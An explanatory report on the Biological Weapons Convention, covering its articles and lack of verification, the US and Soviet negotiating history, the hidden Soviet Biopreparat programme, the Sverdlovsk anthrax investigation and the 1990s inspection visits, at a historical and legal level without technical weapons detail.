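# The Biological Weapons Convention: banning a weapon that many states could make

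## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and what does it leave out?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty whose members agree not to make or keep biological weapons, or help anyone else get them. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties (states legally bound by the treaty) in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide for governments that have not yet joined. None of the Convention's 15 articles provides for inspectors.

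A biological weapon, as UNODA describes it, spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. The organisms may be bacteria, viruses or fungi, among others. A toxin is a poison that comes from a living thing, or a synthetic equivalent. The weapon generally has two parts, the agent and a way to deliver it. An attacker could use it against an army, but could also infect livestock or crops to cause food shortages.

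### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Before 1972 the main rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose members promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. They could still develop, test and stockpile them. Several members also joined with a reservation keeping the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first. The United States ran an offensive programme (organised state work to develop or produce biological weapons) from 1943 to 1969, and the Soviet Union had one from the 1920s.

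The Convention supplements the Protocol, according to UNODA's overview of the treaty, *Biological Weapons Convention*. It covers the stages before a weapon is used, when a breach can be harder to detect. If a state uses a banned weapon, other governments can at least investigate what made the victims ill, but a state that only possesses one can keep it hidden for years.

### The ban and its test of purpose

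Under Article I, each state party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two things. The first is any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The second is weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Because of the words "never in any circumstances", a state party may not keep a stock even to retaliate in kind after a biological attack, an option that the Geneva reservations had left open.

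Article I bans biological agents and toxins according to their intended purpose and quantity, rather than by listing forbidden germs. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A factory may legally grow a disease-causing bacterium to make a vaccine, but growing the same bacterium for an army to use in a weapon is illegal, even if the equipment and the training of the staff are identical. Because the article bans development and production, the work is illegal even before anyone fills a bomb.

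Much of biology is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and hostile purposes. A treaty that banned a bacterium outright would also have banned the vaccine made from it. A fixed list of banned agents would also have become outdated, since anyone who altered an organism or found a new one could claim that the treaty didn't cover it. The general purpose criterion covers agents unknown in 1972 and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to toxins made in a laboratory as well as those from plants.

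The drawback of a ban based on purpose is that an outsider cannot tell what an agent is for by looking at the vessel that holds it. Quantity gives some evidence. A hospital laboratory can easily justify keeping a small sample for diagnosis, but a plant's operators would need to explain why they were growing far more than any vaccine campaign could use. The drafters set no numerical limit for any agent, though, so quantity is only evidence of purpose, and an outsider has no separate legal limit to measure it against.

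The word "protective" makes the line even harder to draw. It permits biodefence, or research on protection against biological attack, and a state may need some of an agent to test a mask or vaccine against it. When they ratified the treaty, several states recorded that they were not completely satisfied with this allowance.

Article I's ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no matching exception for protective work. This led to a dispute in September 2001, when the *New York Times* described secret American projects, including one to build a working biological bomblet. The US government said the work was defensive and complied with the treaty. Several international lawyers replied that the ban on munitions has no exceptions, even for defensive work.

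Article I's list of banned acts omits use and research. Use was left out because the Geneva Protocol already covered it. In 1996 the parties confirmed at a review conference (the meeting they hold about every five years to examine how the treaty is working) that use would violate the Convention too, and nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring it, which Article I bans. The omission of research matters more. A scientist may study how a dangerous organism behaves, and Article I applies only when the study turns into development, but it does not define when that happens.

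### The other working articles

Article II required each party to destroy the weapons it already had, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. For the original members, that meant by 26 December 1975. The treaty gave no government a right to inspect another's compliance. The United States, for example, relied on its own officials. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the President that their organisations had been in full compliance as of the December deadline.

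Article III forbids parties from transferring biological weapons to anyone, or assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to acquire them. "Anyone" includes terrorist groups and companies as well as governments.

Article IV requires each party to take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its control. According to UNODA, the treaty does not apply automatically in domestic law, so each party must adopt measures of its own choosing. Without them, the Convention would bind a government but give its police and courts no legal basis for acting against a private citizen. Because the choice is left to each party, the pace has varied. The United States, for example, enacted its main implementing law in 1990, fifteen years after ratifying the Convention. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states,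 including those outside the Convention, to outlaw the making or possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups.

A state that thinks another is cheating can turn to Article V, under which the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises. They can do this between two governments or in a formal meeting of all the parties, but the suspected state decides how much it will show.

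Article VI goes further by allowing a party that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, and it requires every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the complaining state is supposed to provide all possible evidence, and the treaty gives it no means of collecting any. The Council's permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are all parties to the Convention, and each can veto an investigation, including one into itself or an ally. Only one state has ever lodged a complaint, Russia in 2022.

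Article VII obliges the parties to help a state that a violation has exposed to danger. UNODA presents this partly as a deterrent, because a would-be attacker knows that all the other parties may side with the victim. But the duty begins only once the Security Council has decided that the danger exists, and a permanent member can again veto that decision. No state has yet invoked the article.

For many poorer members, Article X is part of what they got in return for joining. The parties commit to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology, and have a right to take part in it. They must also carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

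Article X could conflict with Article III. An exporting state that refuses to sell a fermentation vessel may be accused of hampering a neighbour's vaccine industry, and one that agrees may be helping a weapons programme. The right decision again depends on the buyer's purpose, which the seller has to guess. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, notes that each state party is left to interpret for itself which activities the article covers and what counts as compliance. Governments have argued over export controls on these grounds for decades.

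The remaining articles are mostly administrative, but Article XIII affects how strong the promise is. The Convention has no end date, yet a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Who has joined

The convention has 189 parties, and eight other states could join. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed the treaty but never ratified it, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it. The total reached 189 in May 2025, when Kiribati joined three months after Comoros, and UNODA still listed 189 parties in June 2026. The treaty that bans chemical weapons has 193.

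Cost does not explain why some states have not joined the Convention. The parties share its expenses according to the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, and UNODA estimates that Israel would owe 11,922 dollars, Egypt 2,954, and Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia 21 each. According to the latest reports on membership, Egypt and Israel are not expected to act in the near future. Chad has started to join, and the rest are waiting for information or assistance or have put other business first.

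Two major powers, China and France, did not sign the convention in 1972 and joined only in 1984. The treaty could not enter into force without the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which were its depositaries, the governments that receive and hold the formal papers of membership.

### What the treaty lacks

The Convention has almost no verification, the arms control term for the procedures by which states gather and judge evidence on whether others obey a treaty. It provides for no inspectors and gives no party the right to enter another's laboratories, either routinely or after an accusation.

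The Convention also requires no declarations, which are formal reports by a state of its relevant sites and activities. This gap is arguably more basic than the lack of inspectors, because an inspector normally starts from what a state has declared and looks for things that do not fit. A state that says nothing about a laboratory does not break any article by its silence alone. Since 1986 the parties have agreed to exchange yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and defence work, which they call confidence-building measures, but nobody checks these reports.

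Finally, the treaty set up no organisation, and for its first three decades it had no permanent secretariat. In 2006 the parties created one, the Implementation Support Unit, which they fund and which works inside UNODA's Geneva branch. The unit gives its history in a background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025). The unit services meetings, handles the yearly reports, encourages more states to join and keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance, but its tasks do not include investigations.

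In 2022 the parties agreed to enlarge the unit from three staff members to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of the unit's officers and an intern as the secretariat of that December's meeting. By either count, the treaty has only a few full-time international staff for its 189 members.

People who disagree about how well the treaty has worked still agree that it has these gaps. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Geneva meetings since 2006, acknowledges in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the Convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. He still considers it a success, because many commentators feared that biological weapons would become widespread over the past half-century and they did not. He gives the treaty a major part of the credit. It is much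 easier to show that the weapons did not become widespread than to show that the treaty was a major reason, since a state may have avoided them for unrelated reasons.

The parties could fill the gaps, but in practice they follow a consensus rule, which lets any single state party block a decision. The treaty's text does not require consensus for amendments. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties has accepted it, but only for the states that accept it. A majority could therefore add inspections to the Convention, but the state that the others most wanted to inspect could avoid them by not accepting the amendment.

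The consensus rule applies to small matters as well as large ones. In December 2025, delegations from 119 states gathered in Geneva for an annual meeting that was due to last three days. They could not agree on a programme of work or the rules of procedure, and they held their final session on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties. They did set the dates of the next year's meetings. There had been no substantive annual meeting since 2022, which CBW Events (2025) traced to Russian objections over how observers might take part.

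## Why did states accept a ban they could not check?

The governments that negotiated the Convention knew they would have no reliable way of checking compliance, and some of their own officials objected for that reason. They still reached agreement quickly after the United States decided in November 1969 to give up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. Declassified American papers document that decision in detail, but there is much less evidence about Soviet thinking.

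### Britain separates germs from gas

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, as the Geneva Protocol did. In 1968 Britain proposed that the standing disarmament conference in Geneva deal with biological weapons first. Several armies still held large stocks of gas and meant to keep them, while hardly any relied on germs. According to *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the British plan was for states to ban germ weapons and pledge to go on negotiating about gases, which raised harder problems.

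Britain followed with a draft treaty in July 1969 and a revised version on 26 August. The draft banned both the use of biological weapons and research aimed at producing them, which made it stricter than the Convention that states eventually signed. A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, whom the Security Council would authorize in advance to investigate. A state that only suspected another of making the weapons had to take its complaint to the Council itself. Neither procedure involved routine inspections. British delegates conceded that verification in the usual sense wasn't possible for these weapons, but argued that an imperfect ban was better than none.

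The Soviet Union opposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones and proposed a single ban on both. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed the proposal with the US Secretary of State, William Rogers, in New York in 1969, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Soviet diplomats argued that outlawing biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look acceptable. Their position also embarrassed the United States, whose forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

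### Why Washington gave the weapon up

The United States had no settled view of its own. Staff of the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and military policy, admitted that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons (Office of the Historian, *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*). The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected public criticism to grow (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The British draft became a separate item for decision only on 30 October, according to minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019).

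Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the choices in a memorandum of 17 November, the day before the National Security Council met. They ranged from keeping a full arsenal of lethal and incapacitating biological weapons to doing only research for defence and for protection against technological surprise. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted only the research. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the memorandum and the minutes of the meeting.

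US officials argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack on the United States. A biological arsenal would add something only if it gave the President a better way to retaliate, and the officials doubted that it would, because nobody could be sure how well the weapons worked or how far their effects would spread. Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, pointed out that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and retaliation another two to take effect. Using the weapons first might have had some military value, but it risked escalating a war, and most nations would have considered it illegal. The officials therefore saw little reason to own a stockpile, and thought research would be enough to avoid being surprised by somebody else's discovery.

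General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued the opposing case. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only 7 million dollars a year. The production plant could start work within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Without biological weapons, the country would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear reply could escalate. Wheeler also saw the difficulty of verifying what an enemy had as a reason to keep the stockpile. Later in the same meeting he gave up most of this argument, saying that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like to see a minimal programme aimed at defence.

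Concern for chemical weapons explains a good deal of the American decision to renounce biological ones. Laird considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence, and complained that people who objected to germ warfare went on to object to gas as well. He warned his colleagues that the country was close to losing its chemical capability. By renouncing biological weapons, the administration could hope to protect the weapons its generals valued more. Nixon opened the meeting by calling the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". The meeting lasted an hour and 43 minutes, and much of it was spent on chemical weapons, tear gas and public relations.

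Another argument was that a cheap means of mass killing would add little to the power of a country that already had nuclear weapons, but might greatly help one that could never afford a nuclear programme. By developing biological weapons further, the United States would show poorer countries what was possible and help erode its own advantage. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's there, made this argument. Wampler records that Meselson also gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use. Historians often treat the argument about poorer states as central, but Kissinger left it out of the reasons he listed for Nixon on biological weapons. It may still have influenced officials.

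On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States renounced all methods of biological warfare, would dispose of its stocks and would confine its research to defensive measures. The secret order behind the announcement (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, 1969) also permitted research into offensive aspects of biological agents where that was necessary to work out a defence. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, which fall between the chemical and biological categories, and Britain added toxins to its draft that August.

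### Why a treaty without inspectors seemed acceptable

Kissinger told Nixon that the British draft had no on-site verification and relied on UN bodies to investigate suspected breaches. If the United States kept only defensive research, it could support the draft, but under any other policy it would have to oppose the draft or seek major changes. Even so, he wrote, "No one argues that we should agree to the Convention as it stands." He recommended that the United States associate itself with the draft in principle, provided that the negotiators could settle questions such as verification.

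After the renunciation, the United States would have no biological weapons with or without a treaty. If the Soviet Union kept its own, Americans would face them in either case. A treaty might at least persuade some other governments to abstain. By this reasoning, verification mattered less than it did in nuclear negotiations, where each side would give up weapons it wanted to keep only if the other did the same.

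One drawback of signing was that it would make the renunciation harder to reverse. Some officials also feared that association with the British draft might weaken American opposition to unverifiable provisions in other arms control proposals, which mattered because the government was about to negotiate with Moscow over nuclear missiles. Philip Farley, deputy director of the US arms control agency, told the meeting that an inspection scheme was difficult to devise, but that the government must look at verification, inspection and complaints procedures before it went further. When Nixon asked whether the British text would allow research for defence, Farley answered that it was hard to be sure. Rogers thought the language was flexible enough, and did not seem troubled that other governments could use the same flexibility.

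Nixon answered the doubters in his announcement. He said he would seek to clarify the draft so that it included the necessary safeguards, and that the intelligence community would "continue to watch carefully" what others were doing, so the country would not be open to surprise. But a paper for the NSC meeting a week earlier shows that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, planned to begin by admitting that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". Mauroni reprints both texts. Offering intelligence as a substitute for inspection makes sense only if missing a Soviet programme would not have mattered much.

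The whole policy rested on the assumption that a state that cheated would end up with a nearly useless weapon. This accounts well for the speed of the agreement, since governments that believe this do not need to bargain for years over access to one another's laboratories. By contrast, armies still wanted chemical weapons, and the treaty banning them did not open for signature until 1993 and included an inspectorate. The end of the Cold War helped to make that treaty possible, so military value can't be the only reason for the difference, but it is surely part of it.

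The assumption was much weaker as a claim about what every possible cheat would gain. Nuclear deterrence protects countries that have nuclear weapons or a close ally with them, and most states that joined the Convention had neither. It also depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, which could be difficult if an attack looked like a natural outbreak. The officials were also judging the technology of 1969, and within four years biologists had learned to move genes from one organism to another.

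If a cheap weapon would help poorer states most, those states would also gain most by cheating. The belief that biological weapons were of little use can still hold for nuclear powers, but then the case for doing without verification covers only cheats that already have nuclear weapons. Even for those, the case depended on the other government sharing the American view of the weapon's value. The Soviet leaders evidently did not share it, since they expanded a secret programme after signing.

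### The Soviet turn of 1971

For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union kept demanding a combined treaty. As late as 20 February 1971, a Reuters report listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* carried the headline "Soviets to Press for Gas Germs Ban". Then on 30 March the Soviet delegation in Geneva submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) lists eight co-sponsors from the Soviet bloc, including the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics of the USSR. Guhin, an NSC staff member, read the draft that day and found it "very similar to the UK draft convention which the US supports" (*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*).

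Guhin was right about the general design, but the Soviet text left out two of the stricter British provisions, the bans on use and on research. Soviet negotiators held that a new ban on use would undercut the Geneva Protocol. Without that ban, the Secretary-General's power to investigate an attack no longer had an obvious place in the treaty. The negotiators gave up this British provision, which would have offered victims of an attack an investigation that no permanent member could veto when the complaint arrived. The final Convention kept only the right to complain to the Security Council.

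The United States did not insist on a way to check compliance. On 23 April, Rogers wrote to Nixon about the negotiations, and *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971) passed on the President's approval for "moving ahead promptly". On 5 August, only four months after the Soviet Union changed its position, the two sides submitted separate texts that were identical apart from the title, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The Soviet Union also received a concession on its original demand, an article that obliged the parties to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. Muskie (1971) drew attention to this article in *Ban on Biological Weapons*, a speech to the US Senate on 6 August.

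France was the most prominent objector outside Washington. It abstained when the UN General Assembly commended the text in December 1971, and it refused to sign because the treaty had no international control. In 1972 it banned biological weapons under domestic law instead. China listed the lack of verification among the Convention's defects when it joined in 1984. The treaty's supporters could point such critics only to the Security Council, where the permanent members had vetoes.

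When Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate on 10 August 1972, he told senators that it would "enhance the security of the United States" (Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*). The United States did not ratify it until 1975. The delay had little to do with verification and came mainly from a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol, which Nixon had also submitted, banned tear gas and herbicides.

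### Did Moscow believe the Americans?

The American papers record the Soviet change of position but do not establish its motive. Soviet leaders may have wanted an easy diplomatic success, or may have seen that a treaty without inspectors would put them at no disadvantage. They may also have doubted that the United States had really ended its biological weapons program.

Wampler reports that the Soviets suspected the American programme had never ended, and he gives several grounds. In 1964 a retired American general who had run the programme said publicly that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. After 1969 some of the research stayed classified, and a defensive programme that could study offensive uses would have looked ambiguous to outsiders. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of agents and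 toxins.

These grounds make the suspicion understandable, but they do not prove that the Soviet leaders held it when they decided to sign. The CIA's stock became public three years after the Soviet Union had signed, so it cannot explain the decisions of 1971 and 1972. Ken Alibek, who became a senior official in the Soviet programme and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. But he joined the programme only in the mid-1970s, and people working on a secret weapon have reason to think that the other side is doing the same. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American biological programme. If he is right, part of the US government was encouraging the disbelief that the rest needed to overcome. None of this is a record of what the Soviet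 leaders said to one another when they chose to sign.

Distrust was quite possibly a sincere motive for some Soviet officials and a convenient excuse for others. American officials had discussed inspection mainly as a way to catch cheating, and had decided that they could accept a treaty without it. They gave less thought to how a government that complied could prove it. The United States had closed its offensive programme, but the treaty contained no procedure for demonstrating this to a suspicious Soviet Union.

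## How did the Soviet Union break the ban, and how was it found out?

The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a historian's statement to the US Congress (Leitenberg, 2014). Soviet representatives signed the Convention about four months later. The whole programme became illegal when the Convention entered into force in March 1975, but it continued until at least early 1992.

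Leitenberg also doubts that the FBI's false messages about a hidden American programme pushed Moscow into cheating. American officials stopped the messages by mid-1971. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention them, but those papers date only from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Leitenberg relies more on his interviews with former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, which convinced him that the messages had made no difference.

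### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The best-known part of the programme is Biopreparat, which the US General Accounting Office's *Biological Weapons* (2000) called "an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise". A secret edict ordered its creation in 1971, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). It began work in the early 1970s under a civilian ministry, but in practice it answered to the 15th Directorate of the military General Staff.

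Biopreparat's cover was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so one more organisation with laboratories and production plants did not look out of place. The cover was also partly true. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Biopreparat divided its staff about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes.

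Some scientists who pressed for the programme wanted research money more than weapons. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, argued that the new genetic techniques had military uses. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in the weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and research funds. In 1974 the government issued a second edict, which promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The civilian and secret programmes then grew together, using the same techniques.

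Biopreparat was one of the four main parts of the Soviet programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others, and the military also had a large test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants had standby capacity, meaning they did other work in peacetime and could switch to making weapons if war looked likely. A peacetime visitor might therefore have found such a plant doing much of the work its managers claimed.

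Zilinskas notes that the Soviet documents are still classified, so estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on former employees. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's first deputy director, gave figures to Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives higher figures. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reviews the long history that Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012.

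| Who gives the estimate | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek | About 32,000 in Biopreparat; over 60,000 in all | 40 in Biopreparat |
| Issues in Science and Technology | About 40,000 in Biopreparat and 15,000 at military institutes; about 70,000 in all, citing Alibek | 47 non-military and five military |
| Strategic Studies Quarterly, on the 2012 history | 65,000 in all | No figure |
| Federation of American Scientists | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories | 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes |
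| Leitenberg | No figure | 40 to 50, plus the test site |

The totals of 60,000 and 70,000 both come from Alibek, so they are not independent estimates. He also counted people involved "to varying degrees", which could include many workers who rarely worked on a weapons project. But even the lowest estimate is about 35,000 people.

The programme could stay secret at that size because few of the people in it knew much about it. Zilinskas reports that it had a higher classification than the nuclear programme, since nuclear weapons were legal and biological weapons were not. American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the word "biological" does not appear in the two volumes of interviews. The security service, the KGB, told laboratory staff that the United States was doing the same work. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the leadership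 reached its decisions or how the army meant to use the weapons.

### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, and doctors do not consider it contagious. Reports of the deaths reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet journals then published the official explanation that people had fallen ill after eating or handling infected livestock from south of the city. US agencies blamed an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. No government took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

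The tainted-meat story had some basis in fact. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep and cattle died of it that spring. In 1988 Soviet physicians visiting the United States reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, heard them with three of his later co-authors. They thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and his team began work there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

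The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, had to rebuild the list of cases from other sources. They took the names of 68 dead from a list that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team had not known how people would receive the interviewers, but Meselson recalled to Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that "everybody gave them tea and cake." The interviews were meant to find out where each person had been before falling ill.

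The team counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew where 66 of these 77 patients had both lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 locations fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther south, along the same line and up to 50 kilometres away.

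Meselson and colleagues then compared the strip with wind records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' first class and the first known illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings. The first human and animal cases appeared two to three days after 2 April. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site on 2 April and that the wind had carried it south.

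This is strong evidence, because there is no reason for people who eat bad meat to fall ill in a line that follows the wind. Russian pathologists who had autopsied the victims in 1979 later published their findings. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised these as also showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. When the full study came out, Meselson called it "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

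It proved where the anthrax came from, but not what the army was doing with it. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979, which Article I allows, and knew of no escape. Meselson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what was going on at the site or what had caused the release. Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, but outsiders could not check this because the Russian authorities had never let Western inspectors in.

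### Pasechnik and the first visits

By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had gathered considerable material pointing to an illegal programme, but it had not persuaded senior politicians to act. According to Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, a defector persuaded them. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed. The visiting teams' reports are classified, so his chapter is an unusually detailed public account, although it comes from one of the participants.

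The defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad. He reached Britain in late October 1989, and British and American officials questioned him. In mid-March 1990 the two governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed the Soviet leadership about it.

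Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew it did. The Politburo had been discussing the matter since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. Leitenberg adds that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev, so he may not have known everything. Western leaders did not press the issue as hard as they might have, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and they had other important business with him.

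Gorbachev invited a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then had to negotiate how long each visit would last, what counted as part of a site and how the visitors could record what they saw. These negotiations took months, which the Soviet authorities used to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of important laboratories by claiming they were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt. Kelly and his colleagues did not believe these explanations, but they had little time, could not examine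 documents and had to argue over taking samples.

The Soviet side had asked for visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. The team saw decaying storage bunkers and other remains of the programme that Nixon had closed, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western complaint. Still, it was hard for the United States to prove that it had obeyed the treaty, because buildings left over from the old programme could look like preparation for a new one.

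### Yeltsin, Alibek and the trilateral process

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Early in 1992, under American pressure, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the Convention, and he signed a decree banning such work. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". The chairman of his own disarmament committee soon questioned this. Yeltsin had also promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme, but they kept their posts. After Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin, the Russian government withdrew the admission and maintained that Soviet work had always been defensive.

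Alibek, who defected in 1992, knew more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that the hosts had deceived the inspectors. In 1999 he told Congress that the programme was still running during the visits and that officials had "covered up the evidence as best they could".

Alibek's testimony is less reliable on matters outside his own job. He said that Soviet doctrine classed some biological weapons as strategic, meant for distant targets such as the United States. Leitenberg concluded that the delivery systems the military had produced could not reach the continental United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Planners may have wanted a weapon that was never built, and Alibek, as a senior manager in the civilian branch, would not necessarily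 have known that it wasn't.

In August 1992, after defectors supplied more information, Britain and the United States protested again. The three governments met in Moscow in September and issued a joint statement, beginning what they called the trilateral process. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Leitenberg writes that it also committed to opening its Defence Ministry laboratories. Kelly's more detailed summary includes no such firm commitment, and he writes that the three sides kept arguing about access to military sites.

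The process began badly in November 1992, when a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute with British and American observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

British and American teams made four more visits in Russia in October 1993 and January 1994, three to new sites and one back to Obolensk. They were supposed to give 24 hours' notice, though they sometimes gave it on a Friday for a Monday visit. Some sites shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but the Russian hosts held the teams to the legal boundary of each site, so they could inspect those organisations only by giving up one of their four visits. At three of the sites the teams still found evidence of weapons work since 1975, including hardened production buildings and safety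 containment far beyond what the current work required.

Russian teams made return visits to three American sites and one British company early in 1994. The drug company Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. The American drug industry remained hostile to inspections for years. The Russians suspected that the British company, Evans Medical in Liverpool, made anthrax, but it had packaged a vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. Its staff, helped by government advisers, gave the visitors the access they wanted and showed that the plant had done nothing illegal.

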